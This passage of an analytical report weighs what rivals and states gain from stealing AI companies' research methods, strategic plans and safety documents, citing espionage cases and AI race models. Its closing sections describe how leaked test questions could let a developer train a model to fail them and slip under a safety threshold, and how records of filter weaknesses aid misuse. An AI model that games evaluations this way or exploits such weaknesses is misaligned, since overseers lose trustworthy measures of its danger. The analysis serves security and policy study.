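The cost of a final training run doesn't include the research needed to learn how to do it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware served many purposes, so the difference doesn't measure research costs, but it shows that the cost of a final run may reveal little about them.

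AI companies spend much of their research money on ideas that don't work. A company might have ten ideas for making training more stable, only one of which will succeed. If each takes two weeks and $2 million to test, and the company tests them one at a time in random order, it will need an average of 5.5 tests, which cost $11 million and take 11 weeks. A rival starting from the same ten ideas would spend as much time and money on average.

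Now suppose the rival steals a list of five ideas that failed. It has five ideas left and will need three tests on average, which will cost $6 million and take six weeks. The list saves the rival $5 million and five weeks, even though it doesn't identify the idea that works.

Records of failed experiments are attractive to a thief for two reasons. Researchers publish failures less often than successes, so a rival has fewer lawful ways to learn about them. Some failures also appear only in very large training runs, which few organizations can afford to repeat. A document explaining why a $50 million training run collapsed in its third week could save another company from the same mistake.

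In 2020, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues advised developers with more computing power to spend it mainly on larger models, with a smaller increase in data. In 2022, a team led by Jordan Hoffmann showed that model size and data should grow together. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it came from experiments on small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a factor of about 3.7 in computing efficiency by 2023, if companies had been following the old advice. Hoffmann's team published its finding, but a company that had kept it secret could have let its competitors go on wasting computing power.

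A record of failures can also mislead a thief into dropping a good idea that failed only because of a programming error or a test that was too small. The notes around a result help a reader judge why the idea failed, which is one reason discussion forums, such as the one a hacker entered at OpenAI in 2023, are good places for a thief to look for such records.

### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

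No comparable accounts exist for thefts of AI research, but economists have measured the results of one large espionage program. East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept a database, SIRA, of the information its informants sent from abroad. Glitz and Meyersson used the database in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) to study whether the spying helped East German industry between 1970 and 1989.

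Glitz and Meyersson's working paper of the same title (2017) describes the data. SIRA lists 189,725 items from that period, each with its date, source and keywords. Most of the informants in the West were salaried employees trained in engineering or science, and many held middle-ranking jobs. The most productive, code-named Froebel, sent 5,344 items in the 1980s.

The two economists used the keywords to assign items to 16 industries. An item tagged "microelectronics", for example, went to electronics. For each industry they then calculated the gap between West and East German total factor productivity, the output that an industry's workers and equipment don't account for. They tested whether the gap narrowed more over the next three years in industries that had received more stolen information for their size, allowing for differences in patenting and in how far behind each industry had started.

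A simple comparison could mislead if the service sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore ran the test once with only informants already in place at the start of the period, and once using the sudden loss of informants. Both versions gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison. Glitz and Meyersson also checked for an effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which had not received the information, and found none.

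The final version of "Industrial Espionage and Productivity" estimates that, without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The effect differed greatly between industries. In electronics, the most heavily targeted industry, the productivity gap was 416 percent in 1989 and would have been 562 percent without the spying, according to the working paper. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and industries that were already close to the West German level gained most.

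The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 16 industries. Glitz and Meyersson's online appendix includes a version that uses three-year periods that don't overlap. The estimated effect was in the same direction, but if espionage had no effect, there would still have been a 5 to 40 percent chance of a result at least that strong, depending on which other factors were included. In a version with one-year periods, the test based on lost informants gave an estimate in the opposite direction.

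The spying also seems to have weakened East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In remarks that the security news site OODA Loop reproduced, Meyersson called spying "a way to keep up" rather than a way to become a world leader. The historian Kristie Macrakis judges the program a failure. She says East German engineers copied a 1960s IBM computer, but copying stopped working when the country tried to make advanced memory chips. Glitz and Meyersson disagree with her about the program as a whole but agree that it harmed domestic research.

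*The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, lists reasons for caution in applying the results today: East Germany had a planned economy, it faced wide trade embargoes, and spying technology has changed. The embargoes matter most for AI. East German engineers could get little Western technology legally, whereas an AI company can read its rivals' papers and use their products, so a theft should add less to what it already knows. However, the pattern of a few valuable items among many ordinary ones fits what Gundlach and colleagues found about AI methods.

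### Secrets first or weights first?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for urgently protecting research methods in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He worried mainly that China would steal the methods for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He argued that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then a leading model, would not help China much without the methods used to build it, and that weights would really matter only once AGI existed. But he thought companies were already developing the methods that would later produce AGI, so those methods needed strong protection years before AGI weights did.

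He also argued that the methods were becoming scarcer. Until a few years earlier, companies had published nearly everything, which is why many could build good models. Leading companies had since stopped publishing their advances. They were also running out of fresh text to train on, and whoever found a way around that shortage would have an advantage that others could not match by buying chips. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, a lead he considered equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

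Those numbers depend on a very long lead. Aschenbrenner assumed that better methods improve efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, which is close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found. At that pace, a 10-fold advantage takes two years to build up and a 100-fold advantage takes four. A six-month lead gives only about a 1.8-fold advantage. He compared stolen methods with American limits on chip exports, which he thought might triple the cost of computing for Chinese companies. By his own figures, stealing about a year's worth of methods would cancel that out, which is a serious loss but much less than 100-fold.

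The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would protect model weights before algorithmic secrets. He says that by the time AI makes AI research ten times as productive, a company would strongly want its weights to be safe from a leading state. He defines safe as an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal them within two years. Soon after that, he would want the same protection for algorithmic secrets, and against outsiders secretly using the company's models on the company's computers.

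One argument for this order is that anyone who stole the weights of a model capable of doing research would also gain most of the means to build new models, because they could run thousands of copies to look for new methods. Patel and Han mention a related point from Greenblatt, that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error. Aschenbrenner says the theft he fears most is of the weights of an automated AI researcher, just before such systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. He and Greenblatt differ mainly over how much a thief could gain before then.

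### Skill, rediscovery and public knowledge

How much stolen research helps a rival depends first on whether the rival can use it. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), the Soviet Union repeatedly struggled to exploit stolen technology, which often led its engineers to dead ends. Linwei Ding's theft from Google has likewise led to no known supercomputer. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument as it applies to most countries and to criminals. It weakens the argument much less for China, the adversary he had in mind, because Chinese companies have strong researchers and many chips. If East Germany is a guide, a rival that is already close to the leader will gain most.

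Even a capable thief gains less from a secret it would soon have discovered itself. If a rival would have found the same methods within three months, then at the eight-month rate the theft is worth a factor of 1.3, or about $30 million on a $100 million run. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for a rare discovery that others would miss for years. The transformer shows that such discoveries can stay useful that long, but its inventors published it, so nobody knows how long it would have stayed secret. Aschenbrenner also predicted, more specifically, that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. The publicly known thefts neither confirm nor refute that prediction.

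A rival may also get much of the benefit without stealing anything. All of the roughly 44-fold gain that Patel and Han measured came from public recipes and public data. A company can also learn from a competitor's product through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit part of DeepSeek's success to distillation from reasoning models. But distillation mostly copies what a model can do, and a rival doesn't learn from it how to train a better one. Theft helps most with knowledge that a published paper or a model's answers would not reveal, such as the settings that keep a huge training run stable or the reasons an earlier run failed.

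Whether to protect weights or methods first therefore depends on the adversary and the date. A small criminal group would gain more from weights, since it could never follow the training recipe. A well-equipped rival can use secret methods now, which supports Aschenbrenner's urgency, though not necessarily his largest figures. Greenblatt's case for putting weights first becomes more convincing as models take over more of the research, because a thief could then use stolen weights to develop methods as well. The thief would still need computing power to test the stolen models' proposals, so methods that let experiments need less computing power would remain worth stealing.

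## What does a rival gain from stolen strategic plans?

A stolen strategic plan helps a rival's managers decide when to launch, what to charge, whom to hire and how hard to bargain, because the best choice often depends on what the other company intends to do. The plan's value depends on how much it improves those decisions, so a rival that would have made the same choices anyway gains nothing.

### What a launch date is worth

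Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to rush out a new product. Rushing costs $200 million. It earns $500 million if a competitor is about to launch something similar, because customers would otherwise sign long contracts with the competitor. If the competitor isn't launching soon, rushing earns nothing extra. The company thinks the two possibilities are equally likely.

If it rushes without knowing the competitor's date, it spends $200 million and earns $250 million on average, for a profit of $50 million. Waiting would earn it nothing, so it rushes. If it steals the date, it rushes only when the competitor is about to launch. Half the time it makes a profit of $300 million, and half the time it waits and makes nothing, for an average of $150 million. The stolen date is therefore worth $100 million, all of it from avoiding the $200 million the company would otherwise waste half the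 time.

Economists call this difference the value of information. It depends heavily on how unsure the thief was beforehand:

| Chance that the competitor launches soon | Average profit without the date | Average profit with it | Value of the stolen date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 (waits) | $30 million | $30 million |
| 40% | $0 (either choice) | $120 million | $120 million |
| 50% | $50 million (rushes) | $150 million | $100 million |
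| 80% | $200 million (rushes) | $240 million | $40 million |
| 90% | $250 million (rushes) | $270 million | $20 million |

The date is most useful at 40 percent, where the company has no reason to prefer either choice. At 90 percent, it would almost always rush anyway.

Plans also change, and AI companies often miss their dates. A roadmap may be out of date after one board meeting, whereas a training method stolen today will still work next month. Suppose the competitor is equally likely to launch soon or late, and the stolen plan correctly predicts which 80 percent of the time. The plan's value then falls from $100 million to $50 million. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, it is worth nothing, because even when it points to a late launch, the company does no better by waiting than by rushing.

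### Costs, legal advice and executives' emails

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of the Chinese army's Unit 61398 for hacking six American organizations between 2006 and 2014. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, the officers took some technical secrets, as well as internal messages that would show a competitor, or an opponent in court, the victims' strategy and weak points.

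The solar panel maker SolarWorld lost mostly business information. In 2012 one officer, Wen Xinyu, and at least one accomplice allegedly stole thousands of files about its cash flow, costs and production lines, along with confidential letters between the company and its lawyers about a trade dispute. Around the same time, the US Commerce Department found that Chinese manufacturers were selling solar products in the United States below fair value.

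A competitor could use these files against SolarWorld, though not to make better panels. SolarWorld's costs would show how far the competitor had to cut its own prices before SolarWorld lost money on every panel, and the cash flow would show how many months SolarWorld could survive that. The lawyers' letters could show an opponent which of SolarWorld's arguments its own side thought were weak, and therefore which ones to focus on.

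Westinghouse, which designs nuclear power plants, lost both kinds of secret. In 2010 it was building four plants in China and negotiating other terms, including technology transfers, with a Chinese state-owned company. Another officer, Sun Kailiang, allegedly stole designs for the plants' pipes and pipe supports. In 2010 and 2011, while Westinghouse explored further business with the same company, he also stole emails from the senior managers responsible for the relationship. The designs could help someone build a plant, while the emails could show the state-owned company what Westinghouse wanted from the deal and what it was willing to give up.

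In a hypothetical negotiation, an AI company would pay up to $120 million a year to lease a data center, and the owner would accept as little as $80 million. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near $100 million. An owner who has read the company's limit in a stolen board paper can refuse anything below $118 million, costing the company about $18 million more a year. The theft transfers that money to the owner without producing anything new or better.

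The allegations about the other victims also concern negotiations, litigation and lobbying. Hackers stole thousands of emails and attachments from the aluminum producer Alcoa, including internal discussions of a partnership with a Chinese state-owned company that Alcoa had announced a few months earlier. U.S. Steel employees received emails containing malware shortly before the government was due to make a preliminary decision in a trade case. Wen allegedly took emails about strategy from senior staff of the United Steelworkers, a labor union, at about the time the union was speaking publicly about trade disputes and related legislative proposals. An opponent who knows which compromise a lobbyist would privately accept can offer lawmakers that compromise at the outset and concede nothing more.

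Many of these thefts happened close to a decision, which would fit thieves wanting information they could use at once. But prosecutors chose which incidents to describe, so the pattern may partly reflect what made a convincing case. Some collection was also long-term. The unit allegedly assigned a fourth officer, Huang Zhenyu, to do programming work for a state-owned company, including creating a secret database of intelligence about the iron and steel industries.

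The indictment is an accusation, and prosecutors described only what a Chinese competitor could have done with SolarWorld's files. It is good evidence of what a state might think worth stealing, but weak evidence of how much any company gained. The East German productivity study doesn't show how much a company gains from stolen plans either, because it measured the effect of stolen technology.

### Starwood's plans for a hotel brand

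Plans can also save a competitor the time it would take to make its own. In 2009, the hotel company Starwood sued Hilton, alleging that it had used stolen plans to create Denizen, a rival to Starwood's successful chain of fashionable W hotels. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hilton settles with Starwood in trade-secrets case* (2010), Starwood alleged that its former employee Ross Klein had taken thousands of pages of documents when he left in 2008. Travel Agent Central's *Hilton and Starwood settle legal dispute* reports that Klein had been president of Starwood's luxury brands, and that he and his colleague Amar Lalvani allegedly took more than 100,000 documents.

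Starwood said the documents contained the blueprints for developing this kind of brand. A newcomer would presumably learn from them which guests to pursue and which ideas had already failed, much as an AI researcher learns from a list of failed experiments. The newcomer might also learn where the owner planned to expand next, and get there first.

According to Travel Weekly's *Hilton and Starwood settle corporate espionage case*, Starwood later amended its complaint to allege that Hilton's chief executive, Christopher Nassetta, and many other executives knew that Klein and Lalvani were using confidential material. The amended complaint also alleged that Lalvani had spied for Hilton while he still worked for Starwood.

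The companies settled in December 2010, so no court decided whether these claims were true. Hilton agreed to return the documents and to stay out of the market for such hotels until January 2013. It also agreed not to hire Starwood employees into its luxury and lifestyle group during that time, and to let an independent monitor check its compliance. The New York Times reported that Hilton would pay $75 million in cash and give Starwood hotel management contracts worth another $75 million. Hilton Worldwide (2010) said that it regretted "the circumstances surrounding the dispute" and that the remaining terms were confidential.

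The payment doesn't measure what the plans were worth to Hilton, because it also ended an expensive lawsuit. The other terms are better evidence of what Hilton stood to gain. The two-year ban takes away a head start, which is probably the main benefit Hilton would have had, and the hiring limit deals with plans that people remember. The same ban would be much harsher for an AI company, because after two years out of a market its product would be several generations behind.

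### Sales leads at Rippling

Rippling and Deel both sell payroll and human resources software. In March 2025 Rippling sued Deel, claiming that Deel had paid Keith O'Brien, a Rippling employee in Dublin, to spy. Deel denies this. Rippling's *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy, Orchestrated Long-Running Trade-Secret Theft* (2025) alleges that O'Brien searched the company's Slack channels more than 6,000 times over about four months, and that he searched for the word "Deel" 23 times a day on average.

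Those searches allegedly brought up customers who were thinking of leaving Deel, the prices Rippling planned to offer them, notes from sales meetings, and training material on how to compete with Deel. Rippling says Deel used the information to keep customers who were about to leave. Deel also allegedly used Rippling employees' private phone numbers to recruit them, sometimes without an interview, and used other confidential information to respond to bad press.

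A later version of the complaint is unusually specific about how Deel allegedly used what O'Brien saw. According to Rippling's *New Evidence Shows Deel CEO Alex Bouaziz and Top Leadership Personally Directed* (2025), one day in November O'Brien looked at a sales channel that listed, among many others, a company considering a move from Deel to Rippling. That afternoon Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, allegedly messaged the company on WhatsApp. Its founder later told Rippling's sales team about the message and asked how Deel could have known "in real time".

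If this is true, the information was useful within hours and would probably have been worthless once the customer signed a contract. Using it also gave the customer, and then Rippling, a reason to suspect a leak. Anyone who steals plans has this problem, because the most profitable response often makes sense only for someone who has seen the plan.

Rippling also set a trap. It sent three people at or working for Deel, including its chairman, a letter that hinted at embarrassing messages in a Slack channel called "d-defectors". Nobody had ever used the channel, but Rippling says O'Brien searched for it within hours. A company that suspects a spy can plant a false plan in the same way, and a thief who knows this has to trust every stolen document less. In the launch example, a stolen date is worth nothing to a thief who thinks four in ten are wrong.

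Rippling's account comes from its own announcements about a competitor, and Deel disputes it. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Deel countersued in Delaware, claiming that O'Brien was a whistleblower who had raised concerns about Rippling's accounting and that Rippling pressured him into telling a false story about spying. *US Justice Department opens criminal probe into Silicon Valley spy allegations*, a Wall Street Journal story in The Currency, reported that federal prosecutors had issued grand jury subpoenas. A Deel spokeswoman said the company was not aware of any criminal investigation, according to Calcalist's *Justice Department opens criminal investigation into Deel over espionage allegations*.

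No court has yet decided whether Deel ran a spy. In February 2026 Judge Charles Breyer found Rippling's racketeering and trade secret allegations sufficient for the claims to go ahead, but he did not rule on whether they were true. The latest rulings came on September 25. Stan (2026), in *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*, reports that Breyer refused to block O'Brien's testimony, even though O'Brien had declined to answer more than 100 of Deel's questions and requests. Breyer also sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration, but he let Deel pursue some claims that Rippling had misled customers.

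AI companies also compete for large customers and a small number of researchers, so sales and pay records would be useful to rivals. Plans that involve several organizations are harder to protect, because a spy can target any one of those organizations, including a chip supplier such as Nvidia.

### Does secrecy about plans make a race safer?

These cases involve losses to one company, but in a race to build a dangerous technology, stolen plans could also affect everyone else. US officials already describe AI as such a race. In the Department of Justice announcement about the OpenAI recorder, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton called winning it "a national security prerogative". Whether outsiders should want competitors to know each other's plans depends on whether that knowledge makes the competitors more or less careful.

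Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice* to argue that more knowledge usually makes an AI race more dangerous. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

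A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his coauthors then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

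In the simplest case, everyone's capability is public. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so its chance of a successful win is just under *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, the value it places on the leader's success times the chance of that success. It will accept defeat only if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, so the leader stays ahead only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the highest safety level the leader can choose is 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 percent.

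If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones can be careful. With two teams, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. A weak team that takes risks wins only if its rival is weak too, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. If teams don't know even their own capability, they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result.

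The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A higher ceiling means ability matters more to the outcome than cutting corners does.

| Enmity (*e*) | Capability ceiling (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
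| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts about AI. Complete ignorance is always safest, but it is no longer realistic. In 2013 the three researchers could argue that AI teams were in effect ignorant of their own capability, because the teams didn't know how hard the problem was. Today's leading companies know much more about what their computing power and methods can achieve, so the last two columns matter more. Of those two, secrecy is safer in most rows, but public knowledge is safer in the fourth, where enmity is lower and cutting corners can easily change the winner.

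The model also assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a contest between two states in which luck can matter. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores after subtracting safety, the first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. If *m* is 1, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time, not much better than a coin toss. If *m* is 10, it wins 88 percent of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the leader always wins and the older model's results return.

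The case for secrecy is weaker when luck matters more. Cutting corners then raises a state's chance of winning by less, so both states choose more safety. They do this quickly if they know each other's capabilities, and slowly if each fears that it may be the weaker one. In an example with enmity of 0.9 and a capability ceiling of 1.44, public knowledge becomes safer than secrecy once *m* falls below 6. At that point, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time. Secrecy is therefore safer only in races where small leads usually settle the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect those conditions near the end of a race or in a well-understood field, and not in early research.

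They offer the missile race of the 1950s as an example of dangerous secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. According to the model, this knowledge should have slowed the race, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The example shows that a false estimate can start a race and suggests that correcting it may not end the race. Their other historical cases fit the model better, but they chose those cases to illustrate it, not to test it.

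Neither model describes a theft, because both assume that the competitors have the same kind of information and know what the others know. A spy gives one side information and tries to keep the other from finding out. The 2023 paper leaves espionage to future work. The models also treat capability as the secret, but a stolen plan reveals intentions too, including how much testing a company means to do before release. If the victim doesn't discover the theft, it will go on acting as before, so only the thief's caution changes. Discovery would probably increase enmity, which makes the race riskier in both models.

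How the thief reacts may depend on whether it learns from the plan that it is ahead or behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are only tentative evidence of how companies and governments would behave. If the pattern holds, a stolen plan that shows its owner pulling ahead or skipping safety tests could make the thief less careful, while one that shows the owner struggling could have the opposite effect.

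In these models, stealing research methods looks more dangerous than stealing plans, because it narrows the leader's advantage as well as revealing it. In the older model, cutting the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent under public knowledge and maximum enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Soviet spies probably brought forward their country's atomic bomb by a year or two.

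So the models don't support a general argument that an AI company improves safety by hiding its plans. The argument is strongest when the competitors are hostile, closely matched and near the end of a race that a small lead can decide. Secrecy also has drawbacks that the models leave out. Armstrong and his coauthors note that it can prevent the trust needed for an agreement to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

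### What a stolen plan would add to public targets

AI companies publish some of their most important goals. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A rival can combine such statements with OpenAI's published pretraining figures, job advertisements and reports of computer orders.

A rival may need only the public target to make decisions that take a long time to carry out. A competitor that wants to match OpenAI in March 2028 has to order chips, find electricity and hire researchers well before then, and knowing the exact week of the launch would hardly change those decisions. In the launch example, if a public statement raises a company's confidence that its competitor will launch soon from 50 to 80 percent, the value of stealing the date falls from $100 million to $40 million.

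Much of a stolen plan's value lies in the difference between what the company announces and what it believes. A company may announce an ambitious date to attract investors and staff while its managers privately expect to miss it. The plan could reveal a later internal target, such as 2029, or show that the company has reserved only half the computing power it would need. A rival that learned this could avoid an expensive rush, and a government could avoid reacting to a boast, as the United States did to Khrushchev's claims about Soviet missiles.

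A stolen plan would also reveal choices that a public target, such as "an automated AI researcher by March 2028," leaves out. These include what the company will charge customers, what rent it will agree to pay, and when it would settle a lawsuit. A foreign government could also learn what the company has privately promised its home government. These details would help a rival in negotiations even if it already knew the target date.

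The most sensitive part of a stolen plan may be what the company intends to do if things go wrong. For example, a company might plan to delay a release by three months if its model fails a certain safety test, but to shorten the test if a competitor launches first. A rival that read this plan could launch early in the hope of causing a mistake, or shorten its own tests in response. The public might want to know about such a plan even more than the rival does.

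## What do evaluation results and safety-case drafts reveal to an adversary?

A company's plan for responding to a failed safety test is often part of a longer safety document. Someone who steals the whole document also learns what the model can do, how testers got it to do this, which questions they asked, where the safeguards still fail, what result would make the company act, and why its staff think the model is safe enough. Some of this information would help almost anyone with bad intentions, though only for a week or two. Some would help only a well-equipped state, and some would help only honest critics.

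### The finding that a model can do something dangerous

Such a finding can be valuable to an adversary who was unsure whether the thing was possible, even if it is one sentence long and contains no instructions.

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency could spend $20 million using AI to look for a weakness in some widely used software, and finding one would be worth $200 million to it. If the agency thinks the search has a 5 percent chance of success, the expected return is $10 million, so it doesn't search. Then it learns that an AI company's model has found such a weakness. It raises its estimate to 50 percent, which brings the expected return to $100 million.

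Only an adversary with strong models and specialists can follow up a hint like this, so it mainly helps states and rival AI companies. The hint loses its value once other developers' models reach the same ability. Repairing the software fixes the weaknesses there, but the model could still find others elsewhere.

Defenders also need the information that evaluation results reveal to adversaries. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The announcement could prompt a hospital or a power company to update its old software quickly, but it could also prompt an adversary to find out who the testers were.

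### What the December 2026 cryptography announcement gave away

Anthropic and OpenAI had to make this choice about a much more sensitive finding. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, they disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

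The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. An outsider could use the dates to estimate which model made a discovery and how long it took. The companies also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On December 2 the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies did not name the algorithms or the companies. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The British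 centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not identify the algorithms.

Outsiders narrowed down the subject the same day. The NSA had also published technical advice asking operators of sensitive networks to check for algorithms missing from its approved lists, and giving examples. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the examples with the cryptography in common use. The examples covered the most common size of elliptic curve, a mathematical object used to secure much internet traffic, but not RSA, an older system. He inferred that elliptic curves of this size were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

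Schneier (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* and later added that a reliable source had confirmed it. He stressed that cryptographers call an algorithm "broken" when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet exploit the weakness in a real system.

Neither company has confirmed this, and the NSA's list is weaker evidence than it might seem. The NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each broad kind, so leaving one out doesn't mean that it is insecure (Garrett, *What do we do with keys?*, 2026). The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi also objected that the NSA had dropped the curve in question from its list a decade earlier, according to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026).

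Still, this kind of advice is hard to write without giving something away. Operators have to know which systems to replace, and an adversary who reads the same list learns where to look. Earlier, on November 30, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. According to the passage int08h quotes, he named four types of problem. Chen meant to reduce a risk, but his leaked instruction showed outsiders where OpenAI thought the risk lay.

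More people also learned the details as governments and companies prepared. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that he could not yet give all the details. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) describes how the rumors narrowed in about two weeks from "encryption is broken" to a claim about one family of algorithms. The rumors may be wrong, but an adversary could use them to decide what to investigate first.

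Meanwhile, defenders could not tell how worried to be. Garrett notes that people took the NSA's announcement to mean that all cryptography was broken, that everything was fine, or that it depended. Prince advised people to assume that the problem also affected RSA, although Valsorda saw no sign of this in the NSA's list. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly to the new algorithms.

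Some people seem to have acted on the warning alone. Within hours, someone moved the coins in four bitcoin wallets, inactive since the currency's first year, to newer and more secure types of address, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. The timing could be a coincidence, but owners can move their coins to safer addresses without knowing how an attack works.

### How testers brought the ability out

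To find out what a model can do at its best, testers may give it extra tools, further training, carefully worded instructions and many attempts. Researchers call this elicitation. A detailed record of elicitation in a safety report would help people who want to misuse the model, if they have the same kind of access as the testers. The record can also contain algorithmic insights that would help competitors, because a technique that improves a model's performance on dangerous tasks may also improve it on ordinary ones.

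The record stays useful as long as people can use that model or a similar one. A company can block a technique on its own servers, but not on a model whose weights someone has already downloaded.

Reviewers need to know how hard the testers tried, because a low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to find it. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts, testers who try once will probably see it fail, but testers who try 100 times have an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one success. The company can publish how many attempts, specialists and weeks the testing took without publishing the instructions that worked.

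### Why leaked test questions lose their value

A test score is useful only if it predicts how the model would do on similar problems that weren't in its training data. Suppose a test of dangerous knowledge has 200 questions, and a model can answer 40 percent of questions like these, so it should get about 80 right. Now suppose that 50 of the questions, with their answers, appear on a website that the developer later uses as training text, and the model memorizes them. It gets all 50 right, plus 40 percent of the other 150, for a total of 110. Its score has risen from 40 to 55 percent, although it is no more dangerous.

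A leak can also make a dangerous model look safe. A developer who wants a low score could train the model to fail the 50 leaked questions. The model then gets only 60 of the 200 questions right, or 30 percent. If the company has promised to delay any model that scores above 35 percent, it would not have to delay this one, even though the model still has the dangerous knowledge.

A developer who wants a reassuring score, perhaps at another company or on a team under pressure to release, may gain the most from stolen test questions. Testers can look for a leak by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. They can restore the test by replacing every leaked question, though they then cannot compare new scores directly with old ones. Replacement does not help if the questions were dangerous in themselves, because a question about the hardest step in making a weapon,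 for example, shows a reader which step to work on.

### Safeguard weaknesses that nobody has fixed

A record of requests that a model's filter misses is the most immediately dangerous part of a safety document, because an amateur with an ordinary account could use it right away.

It may also stay useful for the shortest time, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can repair the filter for every customer at once. The repair ends the harm only if it covers the whole weakness, not just the examples in the report, and it cannot take back answers people have already obtained. Old reports keep some value after the repairs, since a reader who sees several of them may notice what kind of mistake the company keeps making.

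### The thresholds that trigger action

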